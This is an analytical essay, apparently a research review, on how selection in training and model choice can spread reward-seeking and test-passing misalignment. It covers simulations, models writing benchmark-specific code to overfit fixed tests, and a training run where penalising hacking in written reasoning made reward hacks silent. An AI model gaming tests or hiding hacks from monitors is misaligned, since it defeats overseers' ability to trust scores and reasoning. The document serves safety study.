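Variety in the training tasks can favor reward-seeking, because practice at reasoning about the grader may carry over to many environments, while ordinary skills may carry over poorly. Each added environment then reinforces reward-seeking further without doing the same for any single ordinary skill. In the toy model, the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to win out rises as its initial probability falls, and the relation is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. If the slope were −1, a trait with a tenth of the initial probability would need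 ten times as many environments. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments of varying similarity gave the same kind of relation.

The result depends on the model's assumptions about transfer and on reward-seeking having an initial advantage. The model also assumes that getting better at a task never makes reasoning about reward more effective. One reader objected that the model leaves out the drawbacks of reasoning about reward, and that if this reasoning works only through ordinary skills, a network might do better to improve those skills directly.

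*Physics of RL* proposes fine-tuning a language model so that reasoning about reward helps it on some tasks, setting how often it reasons about reward at the start, and training it on different numbers of environments. Nobody seems to have run this test. The Kimi and GPT-OSS runs are slight evidence against the idea that more varied environments favor a general pursuit of reward. Their environments were fairly varied, but what the models learned looked more like a large collection of coding tricks.

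### The objection that selection arguments prove too much

Critics doubt that arguments of this type can support much. They object that saying training "selects for" reward-seeking leaves out how strong the selection is, what mechanism carries it out, and what behaviors it can act on. A trait can be very advantageous and still never appear. Suppose an exploit requires thirty exact choices in a row, and the model makes each one half the time. It will find the exploit about once in a billion attempts. In a run as long as the one by Lyu and colleagues, which had 76,800 answers, the exploit would have roughly a one-in-14,000 chance of appearing even once, however large the reward.

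The critics also point out that countless different traits could produce the same scores. A model rewarded for human approval might seek approval in every situation, or in every situation except some that never came up in training. Selection favours both equally, so predicting which one training will produce requires knowing how the network learns. Once that is known, selection adds little to the prediction.

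I find the first objection persuasive for traits that have not yet appeared, and Lyu and colleagues' experiment supports it. The judges had an obvious weakness, which was that they accepted a lone brace, but the untouched model never exploited it.

Selection arguments can predict the spread of traits that already vary in a population. If the models that cheat more also score higher, the covariance between cheating and score is positive, and the next round of copying will spread cheating. This prediction doesn't require knowing how the weights produce cheating. Selection arguments therefore suit population-based training better than gradient training. The exploit step copies an existing trait from another model, whereas gradient training has to develop it through small changes to the current model.

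A second reply is specific to reward-seeking. If a grader's flaws are common, a model that works out what the grader rewards will nearly always do slightly better than one that just does the task, and small advantages add up over a long run. That seems right, but a small advantage has little effect when the habit is also rare, because *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) multiplies the two.

Neither reply helps much with the second objection, because even if every model in a population reasons about reward, the models may do so for different reasons.

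### Copying whole models and reinforcing single actions

Selection can also favour different behaviour depending on what it selects. Gradient training reinforces actions. In the basic version, it strengthens each action according to the rewards that follow, with later rewards counting for less:

*G* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the immediate reward, *r*₁ is the next one, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. If *γ* is 0.9, a reward twenty steps later counts for 12% of its value. Redwood Research distinguishes a model that seeks reward over a whole episode from one that seeks it for each action. The two behave alike when there is a single reward at the end and no discounting, as is usual for language models. They behave differently when rewards arrive at several points, or when the training method caps the size of each update. Redwood Research suggests that a model that seeks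 reward for each action might be safer, because it would be very hard to seize control in one action.

Population-based training copies models based on their overall scores rather than their individual actions, so an action that hurts a model at first can still help it if the benefit comes any time before the score is taken.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested the effect of this difference. In their simplest task, a learner predicts two random numbers, both zero on average, so it should always answer zero. But if its second prediction is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. The false prediction adds 0.25 to the squared error now and removes the first number's variance from the error at the next step, so over time it lowers the total error whenever that variance is above 0.25.

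Ordinary gradient training lowers the error on the present step only, so it doesn't reward a learner for making later steps easier, and the learner passes the test. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training with truncation selection, leaving the measure of performance unchanged, learners often failed badly. Any learner that happened to predict above 0.5 made its own later steps easier, which made it more likely to be copied.

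A second task had the same structure. An agent played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, and the researchers set *γ* to zero so that only the immediate reward should matter. Such an agent should always defect, and agents trained with plain learning algorithms mostly did. With population-based training, agents could learn to cooperate with their future selves, even though the researchers wanted an agent that ignores the future.

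The researchers also simulated a news recommender, which can predict clicks better by learning what its users like or by changing the users until they are easier to predict. Recommenders trained with population-based training shifted users' interests earlier, faster and further than those trained without it. They had also changed their users more when the two groups were compared at the same level of performance.

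These are small simulations designed to contain the incentive. In most puzzles and coding tasks used to train language models, the environment resets after every attempt, so a model cannot make its next attempt easier. The risk is greater for agents with lasting memory and for models whose outputs affect the data they later learn from.

Gradient training and copying also differ in which traits they preserve. If a habitually cautious model gives bold answers and a grader scores those answers higher, gradient training strengthens the boldness and wears away the caution. But if a model is bold only when graded, it gets a high score and its copy inherits its caution everywhere else. Copying would preserve a worse trait in the same way. Population-based training alternates between the two, so how much of the untested behaviour survives depends on how far each copy trains before the next comparison.

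*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* is more favorable to selecting whole systems. It describes many systems as a fast learning process that may be misguided, constrained by a slower one based on real outcomes, such as bankruptcy for a firm. On that view, copying guards against the gradient's mistakes, which it can do if the score used for copying is closer to the true value than the training objective is. In Krueger and colleagues' tasks, both processes used the same measure, and the slower one only favored exploiting it over a longer period.

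They also tried a remedy they call context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that a learner that makes the future easier does so for another learner. If there are more learners than steps between comparisons, no learner meets the results of its own actions before the next round of copying. Context swapping removed the problem in the two small tasks but did not work well in the news simulation.

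## A simulation of selection by imperfect alignment tests

Krueger and colleagues studied learners that could exploit one known flaw. Eicher simulated a whole population of models in which reproduction depended on an alignment test that only partly tracked true value.

Eicher simulated each model as a list of beliefs and did not train any neural networks. Each belief has a test signal, which is how good it looks to an evaluator, and a true value, which is how much good or harm it would do. Under Eicher's weak definition, a belief is deceptive if its test signal is positive and its true value is negative. The models don't plan, so the simulation is really about harmful traits that look good on a test.

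### How the simulated models reproduce

In the simplest version, signals and values both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their correlation, *ρ*, measures the quality of the test. The test measures true value perfectly at *ρ* = 1 and provides no information about it at *ρ* = 0.

*Evolution of Alignment and Values*, an earlier version of the study, gives the full settings. The simulation has 300 models, each with 50 beliefs from a pool of 3,000. The test has 100 questions, and each question activates a random tenth of the beliefs. A model's score on a question is the average signal of its activated beliefs, and its total score *F* is the average over questions, so *F* is close to the mean signal of all 50 of its beliefs.

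The next generation also has 300 places. For each one, the program picks model *i* as the parent with probability

e^(*βF*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*βF*ⱼ).

This softmax rule is the exponential weighting that Rattray and Shapiro analysed, and *β* sets the strength of selection. Among random models, the mean signal has a standard deviation of 1/√50, or 0.14. A model one standard deviation ahead of another therefore has, on average, 1.15 times as many children at *β* = 1 and 8.3 times as many at *β* = 15.

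Children are exact copies of their parents under plain inheritance. With mutation, the program has a 1% chance of replacing each inherited belief with a random one from the pool, so about 40% of children differ from their parents. Eicher intends the population to represent AI models in general, where higher-scoring models are used more and therefore have more successors. The same rules could also describe copying within a single training run.

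### The share of deceptive beliefs at the start

Some beliefs are deceptive before any selection takes place. To find how many, write the true value as

*v* = *ρa* + √(1 − *ρ*²) *z*,

where *a* is the signal and *z* is an independent standard normal variable. Plot each belief as a point, with *a* on the horizontal axis and *z* on the vertical one. All directions from the origin are equally likely, so the share of beliefs in any wedge is the wedge's angle divided by 2*π*. Deceptive beliefs have *a* > 0 and *v* < 0. They fill the wedge that runs from straight down to a line lying arcsin(*ρ*) below the horizontal axis, and its angle is *π*/2 − arcsin(*ρ*). Hence

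deceptive share = 1/4 − arcsin(*ρ*)/2*π*.

Sheppard found the underlying formula in 1898, according to SAS's *Compute multivariate normal orthant probabilities*. It gives the share of deceptive beliefs, those that look good but do harm, as 25% at *ρ* = 0 and 17% at *ρ* = 0.5. Even with a fairly good test, at *ρ* = 0.8, the share is 10%.

### Selection without mutation

After 100 generations without mutation, the average deceptive share ranged from 0.347 at *ρ* = 0 to 0 at *ρ* = 1. Raising *β* from 1 to 15 mostly affected how quickly the population settled, and the final share stayed between 0.190 and 0.214.

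A rough calculation reproduces these figures. If children are exact copies, every final model is a copy of one of the 300 random starting models. The best of 300 should have a mean signal about 2.87 standard deviations above average, or 0.41. The table shows the deceptive share such a model would have.

| *ρ* | Share at the start | Estimate for the best of 300 | Share at the end of the simulation |
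|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.347 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.190 to 0.214 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At *ρ* = 0 the deceptive share rises because selection favours positive signals and half of all beliefs with positive signals are harmful. The set-up already implies this result. *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)* (Mattsson, 2025) reports a similar dependence on the judge in a small game model of training on human feedback. Training leads to aligned behaviour under ideal conditions, but rewards misalignment when the judge is biased.

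When there is no mutation, selection seems to drive change in the test score more than drift does, although Eicher describes drift as the main driver. Even at *β* = 1, a lead of one standard deviation gives *s* ≈ 0.15, so *N*|*s*| is about 45 and selection easily dominates. Chance has its effect earlier, when the program randomly assigns each model its 50 beliefs.

Eicher also stresses that the outcome varies between runs even at *ρ* = 0.8. On the same calculation, the winning model would have about 11% deceptive beliefs on average, or five or six out of 50, and chance would put most runs between one and ten. With 5,000 independent beliefs per model instead of 50, the standard deviation of that share would shrink from 4.4 percentage points to 0.4. The variation therefore depends heavily on how many separate beliefs a model has, and nobody knows how to count them in a real network.

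### Three clusters of beliefs

The next version replaces the single bell curve with three clusters of beliefs. Within each cluster, signal and value are unrelated.

| Cluster | Mean signal | Mean true value | Beliefs that count as deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.7 | 0.7 | 8% |
| Neutral | 0.2 | 0.1 | 31% |
| Deceptive | 0.7 | −0.7 | 91% |

The last column follows from the means and the spread of each cluster, which is 0.3 for signals and 0.5 for values. Many neutral beliefs happen to have a slightly positive signal and a slightly negative value, which is enough to meet the definition.

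When Eicher set the deceptive cluster to 10%, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 0.318. The earlier version of the study calls this kind of increase troubling, but the two figures measure different things. The 10% counts members of one cluster, while the 0.318 counts every belief that meets the definition of deceptive, including those in the other two clusters.

The starting share of deceptive beliefs, counted the same way, was already close to the final share. The listed settings put the benign and neutral clusters at 30% each and the third at 10%, which totals 70%. If the program scales these shares to total 100%, 30% of beliefs are deceptive at the start. If the other two clusters instead split the remaining 90% equally, the figure is 27%. In either case, selection added between two and five percentage points rather than tripling the share.

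The clusters isolate a real problem. A benign belief and a deceptive one have the same average signal, so stronger selection (a higher *β*) cannot separate them and only removes neutral beliefs faster.

### Adding mutation

At *β* = 15, mutation raised the average final test score from 0.698 to 0.962. The best of 300 random models from these clusters should score about 0.70, so without mutation, selection had simply picked out the best starting model. Mutation kept introducing new beliefs, and selection kept the ones with high signals, which pushed the score well above that of any starting model.

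With mutation, true value fell slightly as selection grew stronger, from −0.058 at *β* = 1 to −0.083 at *β* = 15. Eicher takes this as a sign that variation lets selection support deceptive beliefs.

However, true value fell because the pool held more deceptive beliefs than benign ones. In these runs the pool was 30% benign, 30% neutral and 40% deceptive, with an average true value of −0.04. If selection removed every neutral belief and kept the other two clusters in proportion, the average would be −0.10. The reported values lie between these two. If the benign cluster had been larger than the deceptive one, stronger selection would have raised true value. More generally, a rising score does not guarantee rising true value when the test cannot separate benign beliefs from deceptive ones.

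Eicher also tried questions that activate similar beliefs together, by giving each belief and question a random vector of 16 numbers and making activation depend on how well the two vectors match. This change alone barely affected the score at *β* = 15 (0.712), but with mutation the score reached 0.992. Eicher attributes the extra gain to hitchhiking, in which beliefs with low signals spread alongside beliefs with high ones. The higher score does not show that this happened, and tracking the low-signal beliefs would test it more directly.

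The number of questions had very little effect. This is unsurprising, because even 25 questions that each activate a random tenth of the beliefs will leave only about 7% of the beliefs untested. Real tests are unlikely to sample a model's behaviour so evenly.

### Changing the test during selection

In the last set of simulations, the test changed in response to the population. In one scenario, the program added questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs every 15 generations. In another, it improved the evaluator every 20 generations by raising the correlation between signal and value towards 0.9. A combined scenario used both changes and mutation. Eicher ran each scenario 53 times and compared it with a baseline that had a fixed test and no mutation.

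| Scenario | Change in test score | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation | +0.150 | < 0.001 |
| Questions that overlap | +0.137 | < 0.001 |
| Broader coverage | +0.005 | 0.470 |
| Changing questions | +0.010 | 0.104 |
| Improving evaluator | −0.101 | < 0.001 |
| Combined | −0.006 | 0.554 |

The adjusted *p* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the change had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons.

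On its own, changing the questions lowered average true value by 0.060. Eicher suggests that it may disrupt the population until it adapts. The changes may also come too late to help much. At the *β* of 5 used here, a model that starts one standard deviation ahead has about 1.3 times as many children each generation, and about 60 times as many descendants after 15 generations. By the time the first new questions are introduced, a few families make up most of the population, and without mutation no new beliefs can appear. This would explain why changing the questions helps so little, but not why it lowered true value.

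The improving evaluator cut the deceptive share by 0.044. It also raised true value by 0.048, but this narrowly missed significance after correction (*p* = 0.059). Eicher calls the accompanying drop in test score a Red Queen trap, after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology that organisms must keep evolving just to maintain their relative fitness (*Digital Red Queen*, 2026). The comparison is loose, because the simulated evaluator improves on a fixed schedule whatever the models do, and the models in this scenario cannot evolve new beliefs in response.

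Much of the drop probably comes from the change in the test. Once signals track true value more closely, harmful beliefs that used to score well score badly, so the same model gets a lower score. Eicher describes the loss as economically destructive, which would be true if customers chose models by their scores and ignored the change in the test.

The combined scenario had the best results, reducing the deceptive share by 0.087 and raising true value by 0.122 (adjusted *p* < 0.001 for both). These are largely the same result measured twice, since changing 8.7% of a model's beliefs from deceptive to benign would raise average true value by 0.087 × 1.4, or 0.122. With the listed settings, the baseline should end with about 46% deceptive beliefs, so about 37% would still be deceptive in the combined scenario.

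In the combined scenario, the test score fell by 0.006, which was not a significant change. This contradicts Eicher's conclusion that the scenario significantly improved all three measures, including this score. A higher true value with an unchanged score would still be a good outcome, but that is a weaker claim than Eicher's.

Eicher also describes the combination as a synergy, in which each part makes up for the limits of the others. The experiment cannot establish that, because the combined scenario had advantages that the separate ones lacked. Its evaluator moved towards a correlation of 0.95 instead of 0.9, and both the questions and the evaluator changed more often. Eicher acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the parts in pairs. On the test score, at least, the combination did slightly worse than the sum of the separate effects of mutation, coverage, changing questions and a better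 evaluator, which is +0.064.

Once a population has converged, a better test has nothing to select unless mutation supplies alternatives. The Price equation already implied this finding, which is the one most likely to carry over to real model development. The simulation is less informative about how to get a better test, because it improves the evaluator using the true value of every belief. Real developers need the test because they don't know those values.

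### Fixed and changing tests with real language models

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) gives evidence from a real system in which selection acts on programs. Three language models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, tried to speed up small programs for a graphics chip. In each round, a model proposed a new version, which replaced the current one only if it scored higher on a fixed set of configurations, such as particular problem sizes. Gallego withheld one more configuration and tested the final program on it.

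Of 53 programs that became at least 5% faster on the fixed test, 16 showed no matching gain on the withheld test. Two of these had no room to improve there, and Gallego attributes the other 14 failures to overfitting the fixed test. In one case, Opus 4.7 wrote a special code path for the benchmark's setting, and the program became about eight times as fast on the fixed test but 10% slower than the original on the withheld one. Nobody had told the models to exploit the test. The remaining 37 gains carried over, so a high score was much better evidence of real improvement here than in Eicher's clusters.

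Withholding a test works only if the models cannot guess it. Three task descriptions accidentally revealed the withheld configuration, and in four cases programs included code written specially for it. When Gallego removed the disclosures and repeated the searches, all four cases disappeared. In one, the program's speed on the withheld test fell from 2.31 times the original to 0.68 times. Gallego warns that secrecy does not protect a test drawn from a short public list, such as the standard output lengths of cryptographic hash functions, because a model can write code for every item on the list.

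Gallego also proves a limit on how far anyone can trust a score after selection. Suppose a search has leaked *k* bits of information about a test with *N* independently drawn cases, and scores span a range *B*. With probability at least 1 − *ε*, the final measured score exceeds the true average by no more than

*B* √[((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/*ε*)) / 2*N*].

If each round reveals only whether the new version won, ten rounds leak ten bits. With three test cases and 95% confidence, the bound is 1.33*B*, which is wider than the whole range of scores and so guarantees nothing. Reducing it to 0.1*B* takes about 530 cases. The bound covers the worst possible search, and typical searches may do much better.

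Developers can also replace the test over time. *ArenaBencher* (2025) describes a method that rewrites benchmark questions to expose failures shared by several models, while trying to keep each question testing the same ability. This resembles Eicher's changing questions, except that the method must find failures without access to true values.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) evolves the evaluators together with the agents they score. Whenever a new evaluator takes over, the system discards the old evaluator's records, so the agents' recorded performance drops before climbing again. This method produced a more accurate grader of mathematical proofs than fixed-evaluator methods did, at a third of the search cost.

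Reviewing papers was harder. A reviewer from one of the comparison methods accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. In the evolving system, whenever a reviewer was replaced, the AI-written papers it had accepted became a test for its successors, which were rewarded for rejecting them. The search then selected a reviewer that was specifically harsh on AI-written papers and less accurate overall than the lenient reviewer.

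## Choosing a checkpoint or a training run with a test

Developers can make a rare trait universal in a single round of selection, by testing a few models or checkpoints and releasing the one that scores best. The risk depends on how well the test separates good models from bad ones and on what the developers do with the models that fail.

### Discarding failures or altering them

Take again the case where one training run in ten produces an aligned model, and a test is right 90% of the time about aligned and misaligned models alike. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a passing model is aligned:

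odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models).

The odds that a model is aligned start at 1 to 9. Aligned models pass the test with probability 0.9 and misaligned models with probability 0.1, so a pass multiplies the odds by 9 and leaves an even chance that the model is aligned. A run passes with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so developers who discard every failure and start a new run need about 5.6 runs on average to get a model that passes.

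If they instead give each failed model the tiny change in weights that lets it pass, the ratio falls to 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9. Bayes' rule still holds, but a pass no longer provides any information. The 50% follows from the arithmetic, but the 10% is a guess about where training would go, since the example doesn't rule out that some of the changes produce real alignment.

| Aligned before testing | What the developers do | Aligned after a pass | Average runs needed |
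|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Discard failures, one test | 50% | 5.6 |
| 10% | Discard failures, two independent tests | 90% | 11.1 |
| 10% | Alter failures until they pass | perhaps 10% | 1 |
| 1% | Discard failures, one weak test | 2% | 2.5 |

The weak test in the last row passes 80% of aligned models and 40% of misaligned ones, so a pass only doubles the odds that a model is aligned. A model would have to pass seven independent tests of that quality to have more than a 50% chance of being aligned.

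Treating two tests as independent is a strong assumption. If half of the misaligned models that pass the first test also pass the second, a model that passes both has a 64% chance of being aligned, instead of the 90% it would have if the tests were independent. Two question sets about the same behaviour, written by the same team, could easily overlap that much.

### When every run fails for the same reason

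The calculation also treats runs as independent, but real training recipes come from people who read each other's work, and two runs often differ only in a few hyperparameters. Alignment might be easy enough that most recipes work, or so hard that none do.

For example, suppose there is a one-in-eight chance that the recipes work 80% of the time and a seven-in-eight chance that they never work. The average chance that a run produces an aligned model is still 10%, and if the first run passes the test, the chance that its model is aligned is still 50%. But that chance falls to 23% if the first run fails and the second passes, 8% if the third run is the first to pass, and 0.2% if the sixth is. Each failure is evidence that none of the recipes work, in which case a model can pass only by mistake. If the developers always continue until a run passes, they end up with an aligned model 12% of the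 time, hardly better than the 10% they would get without testing.

Testing still helps whenever some recipes work and others don't. In the favourable case above, it raises the chance of alignment from 80% to 97%. It is sensible to count the failures and to be very suspicious of a pass that comes after many of them.

Another objection is that training against the test might raise the share of aligned models as well as teach models to pass. Suppose it makes every model pass but brings the aligned share up to 60%. That is better than the 50% from discarding, and it takes one run instead of 5.6. If the aligned share rises only to 30%, and misaligned models then pass half as often as aligned ones, 46% of the models that pass are aligned, which is slightly worse than discarding. So which policy is better depends on whether training improves the starting odds by more than it weakens the test.

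Training on a test may improve a model early on, when it may be too weak to fake a pass. The easiest way to pass is then to behave well, and the habit could last as the model becomes more capable. A capable model can fake the pass, so training need not change anything else. Some tests would do harm at any stage. For example, a penalty for admitting mistakes favours models that hide them over honest models that still make a few, so a pass becomes evidence against alignment.

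Although the passing and failing models are close together, a penalty for failing the test may not lead training to the passing one. If the rest of the training objective favours the failing model by ten units of loss, a penalty of one unit will rarely overcome that. The penalty is most dangerous when the rest of the objective is nearly equal for the two models, because the penalty then determines which one training finds.

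Cost also limits the discarding policy, because a company that spends billions on a training run will not throw away many. If the developers in the original example can afford three runs, and release a failed model when all three fail, they get an aligned model 23% of the time. If they can afford only one run, the test makes no difference. Developers may do better to use a good test on small, disposable runs, find out which recipes produce bad models, and improve the odds before the expensive run begins.

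### Taking the highest score

Developers usually choose the model with the best score rather than the first one that clears a threshold. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, prove when this raises the risk of choosing a misaligned model. In their setup, a developer draws *k* candidates independently and keeps the one with the highest score, and *η*(*s*) is the share of candidates with score *s* that are misaligned. If *η* never falls as the score rises, the winner is at least as likely to be misaligned as a random candidate, and a larger *k* never lowers the risk. If *η* never rises with the score, the reverse holds.

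The result holds because the best of *k* scores tends to be higher than a single score, and the gap grows with *k*. The winner's chance of being misaligned is the average of *η* over those higher scores, so it rises with *k* if *η* increases with the score and falls if *η* decreases. Africa and Mani state the result for several answers from one model to one prompt, but it also applies to several runs of one training recipe.

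A problem arises when *η* changes direction at the highest scores. Suppose that aligned and misaligned models have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and that a threshold halfway between the two averages classifies models correctly 90% of the time. High scores are then good evidence of alignment. Now suppose that one run in a hundred produces a misaligned model that recognises the test and gets a perfect score.

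| Rule | Chance of alignment, no cheats | Chance of alignment, 1% cheats |
|---|---|---|
| First model to pass | 50% | 48% |
| Highest of 10 | 57% | 52% |
| Highest of 100 | 98% | 36% |

A hundred runs have a 63% chance of including at least one cheat, and the highest-score rule will always choose a cheat if there is one. The first-pass rule chooses a cheat only about 5% of the time, however many runs there are. Searching more runs for the best score therefore protects very well against ordinary bad models but very poorly against a rare one built to score well. The developers would also see nothing odd about the cheat's high score, since the winner's curse makes any winner look better than it is.

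### Selection among a model's own answers

Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute tested this kind of selection in consistency training, which fine-tunes a model to give similar answers across different samples, wordings or formats. Consistency training needs few human labels because it uses the model's own outputs or internal activations as the target.

The researchers fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways: hacking rewards, being broadly misaligned, agreeing with a user's wrong arithmetic (sycophancy), or relying on an irrelevant clue when rating restaurant reviews. They then applied seven consistency methods and measured the bad behaviour again. One method samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average probability under the model. Another generates answers in three different ways and uses a separate small model to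 pick one.

Across 602 runs, the effect depended heavily on the behaviour. Emergent misalignment became less common in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%. Reliance on the irrelevant clue fell in half of the runs, as it would by chance. Sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs, and in 15% of those using the method that keeps the most probable answer.

Selection explains little of this. For most combinations of method and behaviour, *η* was nearly flat. In a 70-billion-parameter model trained to hack rewards, for example, the share of misaligned answers varied only between 47% and 56% from one tenth of the scores to another. Suppose this share changes in a straight line with an answer's rank, by *b* points from the lowest score to the highest. Keeping the best of *k* then changes it by

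*b* × (*k*/(*k* + 1) − 1/2).

With *b* at about ten points, choosing the best of three candidates would shift misalignment by 2.5 points, and choosing the best of sixteen would shift it by 4.4. Some of the measured changes were far larger. When the researchers varied *k* from 1 to 16 in a smaller model, reward hacking fell by 17 points under one method and 22 under another even at *k* = 1, where there is only one candidate and so no selection. Larger values of *k* reduced it little or no further.

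A control experiment also removed selection by training models on their own single most likely answers, with no scoring. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average and sycophancy by 0.7. But sycophancy rose by 4.2 points when models trained on the most probable of three answers, and by 7.8 when they revised their own drafts first. Africa and Mani conclude that selection or refinement drives the rise in sycophancy, while training on self-generated text reduces the other faults. The first claim has weaker support than the second, because revising a draft is not selection among candidates, and the difference from the control was statistically significant for only one method, which filters out answers that change with the format.

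They suggest that sycophancy survives because it is uniform. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, whereas reward hacks took many forms, so training a model towards its own typical output would tend to preserve sycophancy and lose reward hacking. That is plausible, but they deliberately planted all these behaviours and did not test scheming, which they expect to be uniform too.

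The fall in reward hacking also came with greater compliance with harmful requests, which a test for reward hacking would not detect. The average compliance score on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Each checkpoint in a training run develops from the one before, so the checkpoints are not independent draws. If misalignment and skill both grow during training, the most skilled checkpoint will also tend to be the most misaligned.

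Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for this in emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on code with security flaws, and trained the same models on secure code for comparison. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and another model rated the completions from 0 to 10. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that it would get a gun.

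The researchers ran each experiment with two random seeds. Two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly misaligned on both seeds, and three others did on only one. Six did not on either seed, and the last had results for only one seed, which showed no effect. For each of the seven misaligned runs, Schreiber and Goldstein tested the checkpoints saved during the full 40 steps of training and found the latest one with no significant misalignment.

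| Misaligned run | Task learning at the last safe checkpoint | Steps taken by then |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 75.1% | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second seed | 87.2% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 93.3% | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 96.6% | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second seed | 98.5% | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 100% | 8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second seed | 100% | 32 |

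On average, the last safe checkpoint had 93% of the skill that the model gained over the full run. The skill was writing insecure code, so "task learning" here means learning something undesirable. The relevant finding is that the model learned most of the narrow skill before the broad misbehaviour appeared.

Choosing by task score alone would have undone this advantage. Every checkpoint after the last safe one was significantly misaligned, and in five of the seven runs the task score rose further after that point. Developers who kept the checkpoint with the highest task score would almost certainly have released a misaligned model in those five. In the other two, the last safe checkpoint had already matched the final score, so developers could have ended up with either a safe or a misaligned model. For DeepSeek-V3.1's first seed, choosing the last safe checkpoint would have given up less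 than 7% of the task learning.

Calling these checkpoints "safe" overstates the evidence, however. The label means that the difference from the model trained on secure code had a *p*-value of at least 0.05, which does not show that there was no difference. By this standard, a gap of 1.34 points in one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base counts as no misalignment, while a smaller gap of 1.02 points in Qwen3-235B counts as misalignment, because the DeepSeek scores were noisier.

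Choosing the latest checkpoint that passes makes the problem worse, because every misaligned checkpoint has a chance to pass by luck. If the test misses misalignment one time in five and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five misaligned checkpoints passes is 67%. Retesting the chosen checkpoint with new prompts would catch many of these mistakes with little extra work.

A checkpoint can also pass one test and fail another. In DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's second seed, the alignment score stayed within bounds until step 36, but the model had already become less truthful by step 3, when it had learned 6% of the task. Of 15 runs where the alignment score went out of bounds or truthfulness fell, only five had both problems. Stopping early avoided the loss of truthfulness in 11 of 13 runs. In the other two, the loss appeared along with the skill or before it.

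Early stopping did much worse when the training data resembled the misbehaviour. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, on average after 39% of the task learning. No checkpoint combined a safe score with 90% of the skill, so a developer would have had no aligned and skilled checkpoint to select.

Adversarial prompts, written to bring out bad behaviour, degraded the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 about as much as the version trained on secure code, which is reassuring. But under these prompts the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved more like its fully trained, misaligned version, so its tendency to misbehave seems to have been present before the ordinary test could detect it.

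Discarding a bad run and training again with a new seed could work for the three models that failed with only one of their two seeds. It looks less promising for the two that failed with both, but the eleven models with two seeds are too few to show whether failures cluster in particular models. If all 22 of their runs had failed independently at the same rate, about one model would have failed twice and five once, which is close to the two and three observed.

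Some developers cannot choose a checkpoint. OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not give Schreiber and Goldstein access to the checkpoints of GPT-4o, so they lowered the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. The lower rate kept 97.7% of the task performance and removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

### Copying the survivors and testing again

So far, the developers have selected only once. Suppose they instead copy the models that pass until the population is full again, train the copies further, and repeat the test. Whether the second test helps depends on why the first one made mistakes. If the errors are random, the second test is independent of the first, and the aligned share in the original example rises from 50% to 90%. If the test consistently misses the same misaligned models, they pass every time, and the share stays at 50%.

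Repetition can even make things worse, because selection between survivors continues. If the misaligned survivors cut corners in a way the test misses, score a little higher and leave 10% more successors per round than the aligned ones, the odds against alignment grow by a factor of 1.1 each round. After 20 rounds they are 6.7 to 1, which leaves 13% of the population aligned, close to the 10% the developers started with. Although the developers discarded every model that failed the test and deliberately altered none, the result is about the same as if they had altered the failures.

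Further training also produces new variants, some of which will start passing the test without becoming aligned. Selection keeps and copies these. Similarly, in Eicher's simulation, mutation raised test scores well above the best starting model's without increasing true value.

Developers who adjust the recipe after each failed run are running a slow version of this loop. It applies much weaker optimization pressure than gradient training, because they learn at most one bit about the test from each pass or fail, while a penalty in the training objective specifies how to adjust every weight at every step.

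### Training directly against a detector

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the effect of that stronger pressure in a Google training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

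During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. Anyone who measured only the words would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the process that set the reward no longer had access to the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions.

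If those features are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, silent hacks became about four times as common, because both the number of hacks and the share that were silent went up. Hacks that the model openly mentioned fell by only about 10%.

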